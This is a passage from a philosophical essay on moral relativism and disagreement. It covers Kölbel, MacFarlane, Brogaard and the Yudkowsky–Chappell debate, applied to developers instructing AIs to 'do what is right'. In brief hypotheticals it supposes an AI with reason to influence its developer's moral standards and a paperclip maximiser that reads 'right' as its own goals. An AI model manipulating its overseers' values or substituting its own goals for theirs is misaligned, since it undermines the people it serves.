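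4. The account could now treat "should" as the word they are negotiating over. Ana would then convey that they should use "should" for what her standards favour. That sentence also contains "should", so step 3 applies to it again.

Plunkett and Sundell recognise the problem and ask, "how should we use the concept should?" They call a normative word basic if its meaning can't be explained using other normative words. They concede that disputes over basic words may have to be canonical, because the alternative can't be stated without using the disputed word.

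Plunkett and Sundell reply that restricting the argument from disagreement to basic words would rescue only a small part of it. Philosophers have used the argument for many words that are probably not basic, such as "morally wrong" and "fun". Anyone using the restricted argument must first show that the word in question is basic, and philosophers disagree about which words are. Some explain rationality in terms of goodness, and others do the reverse. Still, Plunkett and Sundell allow that the restricted argument might have some force in Hare's case, if the missionary and the cannibals are talking about what is good and not just what is *morally* good. Their account may therefore be weakest for Hare's case, the example they use to introduce it.

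A relativist could stop the regress at step 2 by holding that "should" means the same for everyone, even though "right" does not. Then Ana and Ben would contradict each other about how they should use "right", and one of them would be mistaken. But the relativist would have to explain why the arguments for relativism about "right" don't also apply to "should". If there were a universal "should", Ana could also skip "right" and tell her AI to do what it should do.

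Another way to stop it is to say that Ana conveys a plan or preference about how the two of them will talk, rather than a claim about what they should do. Plunkett and Sundell allow for this, since their idea of disagreement covers plans as well as beliefs. This is probably the better option for an indexical relativist. But it again relies on disagreement in attitude, this time about a word, so it still faces Dreier's question about why a clash of preferences should count as a disagreement. And if preferences can explain the disagreement, the relativist may as well use Ana's and Ben's preferences about the lie.

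A relativist might also avoid "should" by asking only which use of "right" serves a certain purpose best. That can be a question of fact, but answering it doesn't settle which purpose to care about. Ana and Ben might agree that her definition would do more for happiness and his more for trust, and still not know which one to adopt.

McPherson and Plunkett raise a more general version of the problem. Anyone who compares concepts has to use some norm, and some norms, such as the rules of a child's treehouse club, are unsuitable. They think it makes sense to use authoritative norms, which capture what really matters. If there are no such norms, the best that anyone may be able to say for a norm is that, judged by that same norm, we should use it, which they find disappointing. They are discussing the view that nothing is authoritative, not relativism. But if the meaning of every normative word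 depended on the speaker, Ana and Ben would be in much the same position, since each could defend a definition of "right" only by standards that the other doesn't share.

### Defining "right" in an industry standard

Suppose that several labs, including Ana's and Ben's, are drafting a shared standard for AI systems. The draft says that a system must do what is right, with a list of definitions to follow. Ana proposes her utilitarian definition, and Ben wants to add a ban on deception. Like the caterers with their menu, they both know that they are discussing what a word should mean. They also know that the definition will decide whether every AI covered by the standard gives the violent man a false address.

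McPherson and Plunkett distinguish the question of whether people's actual moral words allow for real disagreement between speakers like Ana and Ben from the question of how important it is to have words that do. Someone who thought the meaning of "right" varied with speakers' attitudes, and regretted it, could argue for changing the word so that its meaning stayed fixed. McPherson and Plunkett call this position revolutionary invariantism. Moore's argument would then give people a reason to reform the word "right", whether or not it refuted any theory of what the word means now. Surveys of how people use "wrong" are evidence about the first question, but they can't settle the second.

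The committee could easily adopt Ben's definition for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. For instance, auditors may find it easier to check whether an AI deceived someone than whether it produced as much happiness as it could have. That would be a sensible reason to choose a definition, but like the infatuated critic's reason for praising the painting, it would be the wrong kind of reason to settle the original dispute.

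Ana might support Ben's definition on moral grounds. If people would trust AIs more, and be happier overall, under a standard that banned all deception, then as a utilitarian she should vote for it. She could still believe that giving the man a false address would produce the most happiness in his case and would therefore be right. She and Ben would then agree about how the standard should define "right" but still disagree about the lie. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that their original argument was about how to use the word.

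If the committee adopts a definition and both developers tell their AIs to do what is "right" as the standard defines it, the word will have the same content in both instructions, even if Ana and Ben still disagree about morality. If they only keep negotiating, their instructions will still differ, because what people convey about how to use a word doesn't change what it refers to when they type it.

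## Truth relativism and the dispute between Kant and Smart

If we explain moral disagreement by attitudes, or by views about a word, we give up on finding one claim that Ana asserts and Ben denies. Truth relativists think there is such a claim. On their view, Ana and Ben mean the same thing by "right" and say incompatible things about the false address. But what Ana says is true by her standards and false by Ben's, and there is no further question of whether it is simply true.

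Max Kölbel, who calls truth relativism "genuine relativism", illustrates it with a dispute between Immanuel Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Kant says that punishing an innocent person to prevent great public harm is wrong, and Smart says that it isn't. According to indexical relativism, Kant ascribes one property to the punishment and Smart denies that it has a different one. Kölbel holds instead that Smart denies exactly what Kant asserts, and that this content is true relative to Kant's moral system and false relative to Smart's.

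### A content whose truth varies

The idea is less strange than it sounds, because philosophers already accept that the truth of a content can vary. The content that the earth has exactly one moon is true in the actual world and false in a possible world where the earth has two. Some philosophers also think that contents can be true at one time and false at another. In an example from Dreier, Dolley Madison once said that the United States had never had a black President, and we can comfortably say that this used to be true but no longer is. Truth relativists add moral systems to the list of things that truth can vary with. The two theories then use a moral system at different stages:

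- Indexical relativism: the speaker's moral system fixes the content, and the content is true or false at a world.
- Truth relativism: the content is the same for every speaker, and is true or false only at a world and a moral system together.

"True relative to Smart" differs in meaning from "believed by Smart". If Smart has miscalculated the effects of the punishment, for example, he may believe something that is false relative to his own moral system.

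A shared content makes reports of moral disputes easy to explain. If Smart says "Kant thinks it is wrong, but I don't", he uses "wrong" once and reports both opinions correctly. *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism* points out that "my moral standards are right" also stops being trivial, because it can be false relative to someone else's standards.

Dreier doubts that a shared content is enough to explain the disagreement. The same mathematical function, which takes a moral system and returns an ordinary proposition, can serve as the indexical relativist's character or as the truth relativist's content. Calling it a content therefore cannot by itself turn a mere difference into a disagreement.

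### Sydney, Mars and Francén's criticism

Kölbel adds the rule that people ought not to believe anything that isn't true relative to their own perspective. Smart can't come to believe what Kant said without changing his mind, and Kölbel takes this to show that they disagree.

Andy Egan's work on self-locating belief supplies a counterexample. In a 2006 essay in Michigan Philosophy News, Egan compares two kinds of zoo map. Maps that show only the layout should be the same everywhere in the zoo, but maps with a "you are here" arrow should differ between the monkey house and the viper pit. Beliefs about what is nearby are like the maps with arrows. Egan, in Canberra, should believe that Sydney is nearby, but someone in Boston should not. Dreier points out that on Egan's account one of them accepts a content that the other rejects, yet they don't disagree, because both know that Sydney is near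 Egan and far from Boston. The person in Boston couldn't adopt Egan's belief without changing their mind, so Kölbel's rule doesn't distinguish this case from Kant and Smart's.

In *Relativism and Disagreement*, MacFarlane (2006) gives two more counterexamples. If you accept at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and I reject the same tensed content at 3 p.m., we haven't disagreed, because Joe may have stood up. In the second example, Jane says in the actual world that Mars has two moons, and June denies it in another possible world. If Mars has three moons in June's world, both may be correct, since each assertion concerns the speaker's own world.

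Ragnar Francén used this against Kölbel. Just as June's denial concerns June's world, Smart's denial concerns Smart's moral perspective. Kant and Smart could agree that the punishment is wrong at Kant's perspective and not wrong at Smart's. Kölbel's theory is hardly an improvement on indexical relativism, because it makes their assertions concern different moralities instead of different properties. Francén made this criticism in his dissertation, *Metaethical Relativism* (2007), but he was not trying to refute relativism in general, and the dissertation judges the usual objection from disagreement inconclusive.

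Philosophers dispute whether the case of Jane and June is a disagreement. Moruzzi and Volpe (2019), in *Interworld Disagreement*, report that Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne count it as one, because someone who rejects what Jane actually said thereby disagrees with it. Moruzzi and Volpe think it makes little sense to ask whether Jane and June disagree, since people can no more disagree across possible worlds than marry across them. MacFarlane later wrote that he did not want to rely much on the case. But Francén's criticism doesn't depend on it, because the case of Joe and Sydney supports the same point without involving other worlds.

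### When two responses cannot both be accurate

MacFarlane concludes that disagreement depends on the circumstances in which people accept or reject a content as well as on the content. He calls an acceptance accurate if the content is true at the circumstance relevant to assessing it, and a rejection accurate if the content is false there. His working condition for disagreement has two parts:

1. One party accepts a content that the other rejects.
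2. The acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate.

The word "cannot" matters. Suppose Mary accepts at noon the tensed content that Socrates is sitting, and Tom rejects it at midnight. Socrates is sitting at both times, so Tom is mistaken. But his mistake doesn't depend on Mary's view, since her acceptance and his rejection could both have been accurate if Socrates had stood up in between.

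Whether Kant and Smart disagree depends on whose moral system is relevant. If the accuracy of each response depends on the standards of the person making it, both can be accurate, and Francén is right. On MacFarlane's proposal, which he develops for taste, the accuracy of both responses depends on the standards of whoever is assessing them. Kant's assertion is then inaccurate and Smart's denial accurate by Smart's standards, and the reverse is true by Kant's. No assessor can find both accurate, because no content is both true and false by the same standards. Kant and Smart therefore disagree, whoever is assessing them.

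This answers Francén, since Kant's assertion no longer concerns Kant's moral perspective in particular. As MacFarlane observes in later comments on *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, it also lets both parties agree that if one assertion is accurate, the other cannot be. This is a stronger conflict than being unable to adopt the other person's belief without changing one's mind.

One drawback is that relativists can no longer be even-handed in the way many of them want. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, imagines Tim and Paul, who disagree about whether stewed rhubarb is delicious, each speaking correctly by his own taste. On MacFarlane's account, an onlooker has to judge both claims by the onlooker's own taste, so one must come out wrong, even if the onlooker might want to say that neither man is mistaken. Similarly, Ana can't say that she and Ben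 are both right about the false address, only that his denial is accurate as assessed by him.

MacFarlane admits that his condition isn't perfect. If Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight, their responses can't both be accurate, because Tom's rejection could never be accurate. But they are still talking about different times. MacFarlane has no better condition to offer, and Dreier notes that neither he nor Egan endorses truth relativism about morality.

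### Challenging an assertion

Dreier objects that the condition can give the wrong answer about Sydney. Suppose we stipulate that the accuracy of a belief about what is nearby depends on the assessor's location. Then no assessor can find both Egan's belief and the one in Boston accurate, so the condition counts them as disagreeing, which they obviously don't. MacFarlane needs something outside the formal theory to show that the stipulation is right for "wrong" but not for "nearby".

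He finds it in what people do with assertions. Following Robert Brandom, he holds that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it against legitimate challenges and to withdrawing it if they can't. You may challenge an assertion when you have good grounds for thinking it inaccurate as assessed from your own position. The speaker meets the challenge by showing that the assertion is accurate as assessed from theirs. So Smart can challenge Kant by pointing to the public harm, and Kant can reply that the person is innocent. Each thinks, correctly by his own standards, that he has won. They can carry on until one of them changes his standards or loses interest, whereas nobody in Boston would challenge Egan in this way about Sydney.

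MacFarlane concedes that arguing about humour and taste can look like a silly game, since people could avoid most of these arguments by saying only that a joke amuses them or that a food tastes good to them. He suggests that the arguments are useful because the discomfort of controversy pushes people towards sharing tastes and senses of humour. Dreier adds that the same explanation wouldn't work for "nearby", because arguing won't bring Egan and the person in Boston to the same place.

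Dreier replies that rules for challenges can't turn just any difference into a disagreement, as his headache game showed. MacFarlane worries that the game is pointless, but Dreier objects that it may not be intelligible as a conversation. Two philosophers who argue about whether human beings are three- or four-dimensional may have no hope of persuading each other, and their argument may be a waste of time, but they are certainly disagreeing. Dreier concludes that the speakers' states of mind must already be of a kind that can disagree before the rules can apply.

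I think Dreier is right about this. MacFarlane has found a real difference between how people talk about morality and how they talk about location. But how people talk about morality is evidence that they take themselves to disagree, and it doesn't explain what their disagreement consists in. An indexical relativist could accept the same evidence and explain it by clashing attitudes. The blog post *Relativism and Genuine Disagreement* (2009) suggests a compromise in which people may genuinely disagree if they can appropriately challenge each other, but a term such as "substantive disagreement" is reserved for disputes about how things objectively are. On that usage, Kant and Smart would disagree genuinely but not substantively.

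### Brogaard's alternative

Brogaard thinks a less radical theory can explain how people talk about right and wrong. Her "perspectivalism" keeps the shared content, whose truth depends on a world, a time and a judge. But the judge is normally the speaker, so each utterance is simply true or false, and later assessors make no difference to it. The three theories compare as follows:

| Theory | Does Smart deny the content Kant asserts? | Whose standards settle whether Kant spoke truly? | Can both speak truly? |
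|---|---|---|---|
| Indexical relativism | No | Kant's | Yes |
| Perspectivalism | Yes | Kant's | Yes |
| Truth relativism, in MacFarlane's version | Yes | The assessor's | Not as assessed by any one person |

Perspectivalism can explain why John says "I was mistaken" after changing his mind about infibulation. Because he is the speaker, the sentence is true if the content he once asserted is false by his present standards. Brogaard also claims an advantage over truth relativism. On both theories, people should assert only what is true by their own standards. Brogaard can explain why, since on perspectivalism the speaker's standards determine whether an utterance is true, whereas for a truth relativist they are only one set among many.

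MacFarlane had already considered theories of this form, and thinks they provide only "faux disagreement". Smart can truly say that what Kant asserted is false, but I can also truly say at noon that the tensed content "it is night" is false without disagreeing with someone who asserted it eight hours earlier. Brogaard's theory therefore seems open to Francén's criticism, while MacFarlane's does not. But how people talk may not settle the choice. Kölbel, reviewing four types of evidence for relativism, later conceded that a sophisticated contextualism can stand up to all four.

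### Whose standards the AI should use

If truth relativism is correct, Ana and Ben give their AIs instructions with the same content when they type "do what is right". But neither AI can work out from that content alone whether to give the violent man a false address, because the lie is right by Ana's standards and wrong by Ben's, and the instruction doesn't specify which assessor's standards to use.

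The developer is the obvious candidate for judge, and on Brogaard's theory the speaker is the judge by default. But the judge can also be someone else. In her example, Mary asks what the president said about embryonic stem cell research, and John replies that it is morally wrong. John is giving the president's opinion, so his sentence is true if the research is wrong by the president's standards. Brogaard thinks the speaker's intentions control such shifts. If she is right, then when Ana types an instruction for a product that strangers will use, an AI would have to work out whether she meant her own standards or theirs.

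If she meant the user's standards, the relevant ones here are those of the man who wants to kill his former partner. If the killing is right by his standards, the AI would be doing what is right, as he assesses it, by giving him the real address.

One can also argue that the AI's position is the one that matters. MacFarlane remarks that when we ask whether people have achieved an aim, we should judge from the position of whoever has the aim, and an AI that follows the instruction is the one aiming at what is right. *Relativism and Genuine Disagreement* reaches a similar result by another route, since its author thinks that moral assessment should always use the standards of the person acting. But if the AI's standards are the ones that count, Ana's instruction again adds nothing to the AI's training.

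Leaving the assessor open makes it unclear whether the AI has obeyed. If Ana's AI lies to the man, she will say that it followed the instruction and Ben will say that it didn't, and on MacFarlane's theory neither assessment is privileged. The answer can also change over time. If Ben later persuades Ana that one must never deceive, she will judge that her AI disobeyed her when it lied, even though she would have praised the lie at the time. An AI that aimed to satisfy her later assessments would again have a reason to influence her standards. Indexical relativism avoided this problem by fixing the reference of "right" when she typed it. Ana could avoid it too by asking for what is right by her own present standards. But Ben would then have to specify his own standards, and the two instructions would no longer have the same content.

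## The exchange over Bob and Sally in AI design

If Ana asks her AI to do what is right by her own present standards, the AI's target is fixed, but she and Ben no longer share it. Yudkowsky's theory of "right" seems to have the same result. He set it out in July 2008 because he wanted to build an AI that would do what is right and needed to know what he would be asking it to do. Within two weeks, the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that the theory couldn't explain how two people, Bob and Sally, disagree about abortion.

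### One fixed computation

Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) describes a simple machine that saves a child from a train. Pressing a button pulls a string, the string flips a switch, and the switch stops the train. The machine starts from outcomes in which the child lives and works backwards, labelling each event that leads to one, until it reaches something it can do. For this machine, "should" stands only for "leads to the child living".

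People label actions in a similar way, but their label stands for something far more complicated. It depends on whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and much else that nobody could write out in full. It also depends on which arguments would change a person's mind, so their present moral opinions only approximate it. Yudkowsky calls this a computation, meaning a procedure that takes a situation and returns a verdict. On his theory, "right" is a name for that procedure.

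He compares rightness to a property that people might see without understanding it. Suppose our brains automatically sorted groups of objects by the remainder after dividing their number by five. Seventeen apples would look "two-ish" to us, just as two apples would, even if we had never learned to count. We would see this property only because of how our brains worked, and no physical tag on the apples would make them two-ish, but "those apples are two-ish" would still be a true statement about the apples.

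A two-place function for "right" would take a person and an act, look up that person's standards, and apply them to the act. Yudkowsky's function takes only the situation, because the standards are already built into it. In his example, someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. If the two-place function takes the drugged Yudkowsky as its input, it may classify killing as right. The one-place function still classifies it as wrong, because the result depends on whether anyone died and not on what Yudkowsky wants. If he went ahead and killed someone, something other than morality would be controlling what he did. Indexical relativists also rely on this rigid reference to fixed standards.

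A person's preference is part of what justifies their choice of ice cream, but a wish to kill does nothing to justify killing. In the comments on a follow-up post, *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers someone who chooses rocky road ice cream because it has walnuts in it. If that person came to prefer almonds, it would be right for them to choose almond praline instead.

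The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) quotes a later version of the argument, in which Yudkowsky says that no change to the physical world could make it good to slaughter babies, not even rewriting some great stone tablet of morality. He concludes that rightness is a logical matter, not a physical one. The blog's author agrees about the babies. But logic determines only how an act rates under a given computation, not which of the many possible computations "right" refers to. On Yudkowsky's theory, that depends on the values of the person using the word, and Chappell's objection applies to this dependence.

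### Chappell's objection

The objection grew out of a complaint by another reader, Roko, in the same discussion. Roko said that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion rightnesses, one for each person, and asked how people could have a sensible conversation if each used "morality" to mean their own. Chappell agreed that this was a serious problem.

Bob says "Abortion is wrong", and Sally says "No, it isn't". As Chappell reads Yudkowsky's theory, Bob's statement is true if Bob's norms prohibit abortion, and we may suppose that they do. Sally could then mean one of two things, and neither would be a disagreement with Bob about abortion. She could be denying that Bob's norms prohibit it, but nobody disputes that they do. Or she could mean that her own norms permit it, but Bob wasn't talking about her norms, so she would be changing the subject. Chappell thought that any adequate theory must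 allow for substantive moral disagreement, and concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analysing morality.

Other readers tried to answer on Yudkowsky's behalf. Allan Crossman compared Bob and Sally to two children arguing about whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better, who argue only because they falsely believe there is a deep fact about it. Crossman thus accepted Chappell's conclusion but tried to make it less alarming. Larry D'Anna said the dispute over abortion was really a factual one about the nature of souls, and the moral answer was obvious to anyone who knew the facts. Chappell replied that D'Anna clearly didn't know the strongest arguments against abortion. D'Anna then read one and still thought the argument was wrong, but admitted that its mistake was in the moral reasoning and not just the facts.

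### Bob's mistakes about his own standards

Yudkowsky answered Chappell in a separate post on 10 August. He did not accept that Bob's standards prohibit abortion just because Bob thinks they do. He thought of those standards as more like a computer program than the list of Bob's opinions, with "abortion is wrong" on it, that Chappell seemed to be imagining. Even a short program can have consequences that are very hard to predict. For example, one program for a simple theoretical computer has only six internal states, but the number of 1s it prints before halting is more than 1,400 digits long.

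Bob could be wrong about what his standards imply. He may believe, falsely, that a fetus is aware of the outside world. Confusion about consciousness may have led him to draw the boundary of personhood somewhere he would later reject. Perhaps he has decided that his Christian upbringing shouldn't influence him, but it still does without his noticing. Or he may think that God's word determines what is right and that God has forbidden abortion. If Bob's standards would permit abortion once such mistakes were corrected, what he told Sally was false.

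The possibility that Bob is mistaken is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theory makes people infallible, but it doesn't give Bob and Sally a common subject. Suppose Bob says "My train leaves at six" and Sally says "Mine doesn't". Each may have misread the timetable, but they contradict each other only if they are booked on the same train. Yudkowsky accepts that disagreement requires both the possibility of error and something that the two people are both talking about.

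Chappell made a similar point in reply. He had meant only that Bob was not wrong about his own moral commitments in this case, not that nobody ever could be. He thought Bob and Sally could still disagree, even if neither would ever listen to reason, and he considered it a significant drawback for a theory to deny this.

Yudkowsky accepted that if Bob's standards really do forbid abortion and Sally's really do permit it, they are not disagreeing, though they may think they are. He also objected to treating moral disagreement as a premise that no theory may question. People certainly seem to disagree about morality, but until someone has explained what that involves, it is only an appearance that a theory should try to account for. This is a fair objection, and accepting it weakens Moore's argument. But Yudkowsky still has to show that most apparent moral disagreements are real.

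### Standards that are close enough

Yudkowsky imagines how Bob and Sally would describe their dispute if they were unrealistically sophisticated. Sally thinks most humans would agree with her if they knew the facts and arguments she knows. Bob thinks it should be possible to persuade most humans of his view. Neither can fully inspect their own standards, so they might turn out to mean different things by "wrong". Until someone shows that they do, they treat whether abortion is wrong as a single question. For it to be one question, their standards only need to be similar enough to give the same answer.

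There are four possibilities, depending on what each person's standards would say about abortion once all their mistakes were corrected:

| Bob's corrected standards | Sally's corrected standards | Who spoke truly |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid abortion | Forbid abortion | Bob |
| Permit abortion | Permit abortion | Sally |
| Forbid abortion | Permit abortion | Both |
| Permit abortion | Forbid abortion | Neither |

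In the first two cases, exactly one of Bob and Sally is mistaken, as Yudkowsky wants. The third is the case Chappell had in mind. In the fourth, each has misjudged their own standards, and if they were better informed, they would swap sides and keep arguing.

Similar standards make the first two cases more likely, but perhaps not by much. People seldom argue for long about acts that all their standards clearly forbid. They argue about hard cases, where two nearly identical sets of standards are most likely to differ. Ana and Ben would give their AIs the same advice on most days, but this is little reason to think their standards agree about the false address.

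Several readers of *The Meaning of Right* asked what small differences would mean for an AI. One argued, apparently in earnest, that everyone else was morally obliged to stop Yudkowsky from building one, since the computation in his brain could not exactly match theirs. Another replied that an AI whose standards were within 1% of one's own would be far better than no AI, let alone one that cared only about paperclips. A third pointed out that a difference in the forty-third decimal place can still mean a lot of suffering when the stakes are large enough. Two people's standards could therefore be close enough for a real argument about abortion, and both people could still have good reason to care whose standards an AI follows.

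### The paperclip maximiser and the pencil maximiser

Yudkowsky illustrated a case with clearly no common subject using an example that a reader called steven had suggested in the earlier discussion. One AI cares only about making as many paperclips as possible, and another cares only about pencils. They can agree on every fact, and each can accept that the other makes no mistake in pursuing its goal. Yudkowsky says they aren't disagreeing about anything and are just different optimization processes, meaning systems that steer the world towards different outcomes.

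The two AIs might still fight over the same factory. Someone who explains moral disagreement by clashing attitudes could call this disagreement, if an AI's goal counts as an attitude. Yudkowsky thinks that stretches the word "disagreement" to cover agents who have nothing to say to each other. He therefore gives up the explanation that most relativists use when two people's standards really differ. If Bob and Sally would never converge, he has to say that they, like the two AIs, don't disagree.

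He warns against saying this about other humans too readily. He thinks even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us if, fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that made them care about other people. He would take such a pill himself if he learned that his ability to care was damaged, because he values humanity and wants to stay close to it. One reader replied that, compared with most humans, his ability to believe in a personal God was damaged, and asked whether he wanted a pill for that too. If he would take the first pill but not the second, he must already have a view about which human traits are worth having, beyond wanting to be like other people, and a contented psychopath could have a different view.

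### Why human standards might converge

Yudkowsky's main reason for hope is what evolutionary psychologists call the psychological unity of humankind. A complex organ such as the eye depends on many genes working together. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation, so a new gene that is useful only in combination with others can't spread unless nearly everyone already has the others. Healthy members of a species therefore share the same complex machinery and differ only in small adjustments to it. The main exception is sex, since males and females can each have complex features that the other lacks. If our capacity to respond to moral arguments is complex machinery, nearly all of us should share it. Yudkowsky therefore said that if humans did fall into groups with different shared values, he would expect groups like men and women, adults and children, or people with particular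 kinds of brain damage, rather than Muslims and Christians.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that people argue about morality in similar ways. If three people find a pie and have to divide it, all of them will think of taking a third each. People also tend to prefer simple rules that apply to everyone. If one of the three is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that fairness is a matter of opinion. The other two can bargain with the psychopath, but that wouldn't mean the three agree about values.

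The evolutionary argument is better evidence for a shared capacity than for shared conclusions. One reader imagined a "something maximiser", a machine that makes copies of whatever object its owner first gives it. Two such machines could be identical when they left the factory, but if one receives a paperclip and the other a pencil, their goals will differ permanently. If childhood and culture supply even part of our basic values in this way, people with the same genes could end up with different standards. Yudkowsky can reply that better information and more reflection would undo much of what culture has done, but evolution does not guarantee that they would.

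A later commenter on *The Meaning of Right* described a case in which reflection doesn't lead to agreement. In this commenter's version, Bob judges acts by how far they satisfy people's preferences, and Sally judges them by whether they follow a rule that every rational agent could will. Both are fully rational and well informed, and neither changes their mind. They use "right" for two different one-place functions, so making the function one-place doesn't make them agree. Another commenter asked whether we evolved to agree after enough discussion or only to expect that we would. People who expect agreement will keep talking, which may be useful to them even if they never agree.

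Everyday agreement can't settle the question either. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether future people will come to share the same moral views, considers two reasons for optimism. People with very different outlooks all value health, wealth and autonomy, and many disputes that look moral are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. The essay concludes that these are reasons to expect only very limited convergence. That seems right, at least about the first reason, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree that they are valuable without agreeing on what they are ultimately for.

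Yudkowsky claimed less than some of his readers thought. He said he was not asserting that all humans would end up with the same moral frame of reference, only that people usually underestimate how much they have in common. He thought present culture was a poor guide to where moral thinking would lead, since later generations might see us much as we see the ancient Greeks. When Roko asked whose rightness would go into the AI, he replied that coherent extrapolated volition was meant to stop the builders from taking over the world, not to produce a morality that everyone accepts.

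### Whether Yudkowsky is a relativist

In the discussion with Roko, Yudkowsky called his theory "real and objective, just not universal". He uses "good" to mean outcomes like the child being pulled off the tracks, and whether that happened doesn't depend on what anyone feels about it. Roko answered that Yudkowsky had only written down his own feelings and then claimed they were objective.

The argument continued for years. Some readers said that the theory was relativist because it singled out the computation that humans happen to care about. Yudkowsky denied this, saying that we should save babies so that they can live and be happy, not because humans care about them. Otherwise, he argued, eating babies would become right as soon as people wanted to do it. One reader replied that a relativist could accept all of this, and that Yudkowsky just says "morality" where other relativists would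 say "the morality that humans in fact have".

Much of this dispute is about the word "relativist". Yudkowsky is right that his moral claims are not about himself or about humans, but the same is true of Alastair's claims under indexical relativism. The lost-disagreement objection depends only on whether speakers with different values use "right" for different things, and on Yudkowsky's theory they do. Chappell described the theory this way in 2011. If he had the basic values of a serial killer, he wrote, he could truly say "Murder is right", because he would be speaking a slightly different language from the one he speaks now, and the killer and the real Chappell would be talking past each other.

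Yudkowsky accepts something like this for aliens. In one of his stories, a species called the Babyeaters eats its own young and regards this as moral. He says that a computer that translates their word as "morality" has made a mistake, because morality is about saving babies. One reader asked why a defender of slavery couldn't say the same about abolitionists. The defender could claim that abolitionists don't disagree with him about morality but are talking about something else, "abolitionism", and that a better translation would clear up the confusion. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that slaveholders and abolitionists were both human and would have agreed after enough reflection, while humans and Babyeaters never would. If so, whether a moral opponent is mistaken about morality or talking about something else depends on a prediction about what both sides would conclude after enough reflection,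 which nobody has been able to test.

Chappell's alternative avoids this result. He holds that moral standards are those shared by all fully reasonable agents, and that it is a brute fact which agents are reasonable. Bob and Sally are then talking about the same thing even if their views never converge. Another reader objected that this only moves the problem to the word "reasonable". Chappell would have to call even a superintelligent pencil maximiser unreasonable, and the reader saw no basis for this except the standards of Chappell's own culture or species. Chappell replied that every theory has to stop explaining at some point. On his view the maximiser would be making a mistake, but this wouldn't necessarily change its behaviour.

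### When both are wrong about disagreeing

Near the end of their imagined conversation, Yudkowsky's Bob admits that he and Sally may differ in a way that no argument could resolve. In that case, he says, "We would agree that we have a disagreement, but we would both be wrong."

Moore thought it hardly possible that people could be so badly mistaken about their own disputes. Yudkowsky makes the mistake easier to understand, because nobody can fully spell out their own standards, let alone compare them with another person's. Two travellers could argue about when "the train" leaves without realising that there are two trains. They would stop arguing once they found out, but it is hard to believe that Bob and Sally would. If a very capable AI worked out both sets of standards and proved that they differ over abortion, Bob would still want Sally not to have one, and would probably still say that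 she was wrong to think it permissible. Yudkowsky would have to call this remaining dispute a conflict and not a disagreement. Stevenson, who thought moral disagreement was mainly a clash of attitudes, would say that they had been disagreeing all along.

On Yudkowsky's theory, unlike the accounts based on attitudes, Ana and Ben disagree exactly when their AIs have the same target. If their corrected standards match, one of them is wrong about the false address, and AIs that worked out what their developers meant by "right" would treat the violent man the same way. If Ana would still be a utilitarian after all possible reflection and Ben would still rule out deception, they have never disagreed about the lie, and their AIs have had different targets from the start. Neither developer can tell which case they are in just by thinking about what "right" means.

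## Whether AIs built by rival labs can share one moral target

Immanuel Kant retells a story in which Francis I of France promised to want whatever the Emperor Charles V wanted. They both wanted Milan. Kant used the story to mock philosophers who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a universal moral law because everybody has it. Each person wants their own happiness, so a law requiring everyone to pursue it would set people against each other.

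Both rulers could have said "I want Milan", but Francis wanted Francis to rule it and Charles wanted Charles to rule it, so no outcome would have satisfied both. One way to check whether two agents share a goal is to ask whether each would be content to leave the job to the other if the other were equally competent and well informed. Two doctors who want a patient to recover would be content to do this, but Francis and Charles would not.

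On the speaker reading, Ana's and Ben's AIs fail this test too. If Ana's AI passed the violent man on to Ben's, he would get a refusal instead of a false address, which is worse by Ana's standards. But the two AIs can both follow their instructions completely if each deals only with its own users. They come into conflict when they need the same resource, or when one can affect what the other does. AIs that share a target can also conflict. Two AIs that both aim at the most happiness could work against each other if one misjudged the effects of a policy, but that one would change course if it saw the other's evidence. Sharing evidence would not have settled the conflict between Francis and Charles over Milan, because each wanted it for himself.

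Better engineering at each lab wouldn't remove the difference. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit separate the direct alignment problem, whether an AI achieves its operator's goals, from the social one, how the AI affects everyone else. Ana and Ben could both solve the direct problem and still have AIs with different targets.

### When each AI means its own "right"

The discussion so far has assumed that each AI follows its developer's standards. An AI might instead use "right" as its own word, and on indexical relativism the word would then refer to whatever that AI's standards favour. Similarly, Arbital's account of extrapolated volition says that for each person at a single moment, "right" names a constant, which we would find by extrapolating that person. The account is about people, but a developer who applied it to AIs would get a separate constant for each one, and perhaps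 a new constant after every round of training.

On Arbital's account, a paperclip maximiser does what is "clippy" and not what is right. But if the machine took "right" to mean what its own values favour, it could follow the instruction to do what is right by continuing to make paperclips.

If both labs' AIs read the instruction like this, it no longer matters whether Ana and Ben agree. However much or little their developers agree, the two AIs might share a target if training happens to leave them with the same standards, and would have different targets if it left them with different ones.

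Two AIs with the same standards may still not share a target. Suppose the two labs run exact copies of one model, whose only standard is to keep "my lab" ahead. The copies have different targets, because "my lab" refers to Ana's lab for one copy and Ben's for the other. They would be in the same position as Francis and Charles. If their only standard were instead to produce as much happiness as possible, they would share a target.

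Many human standards set different goals for different people who hold them. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes the philosopher David Lewis as writing "Of course our moral aims are egocentric." Nolan explains that egocentric aims in this sense include concern for my family, my country or my planet, so Lewis did not mean that our moral aims are selfish. Two parents may both hold that parents should put their own children first, yet each will want the last place in a lifeboat for their own child. So two AIs that serve different people share a target only if they have a common standard and it sets the same goal for everyone who holds it.

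### If Ana and Ben would agree after enough reflection

Each AI could aim at its developer's idealised standards instead of the present ones. If those matched, the AIs would share a target while their developers went on arguing. But the idealised standards would have to match on every choice the AIs face, not just on the false address.

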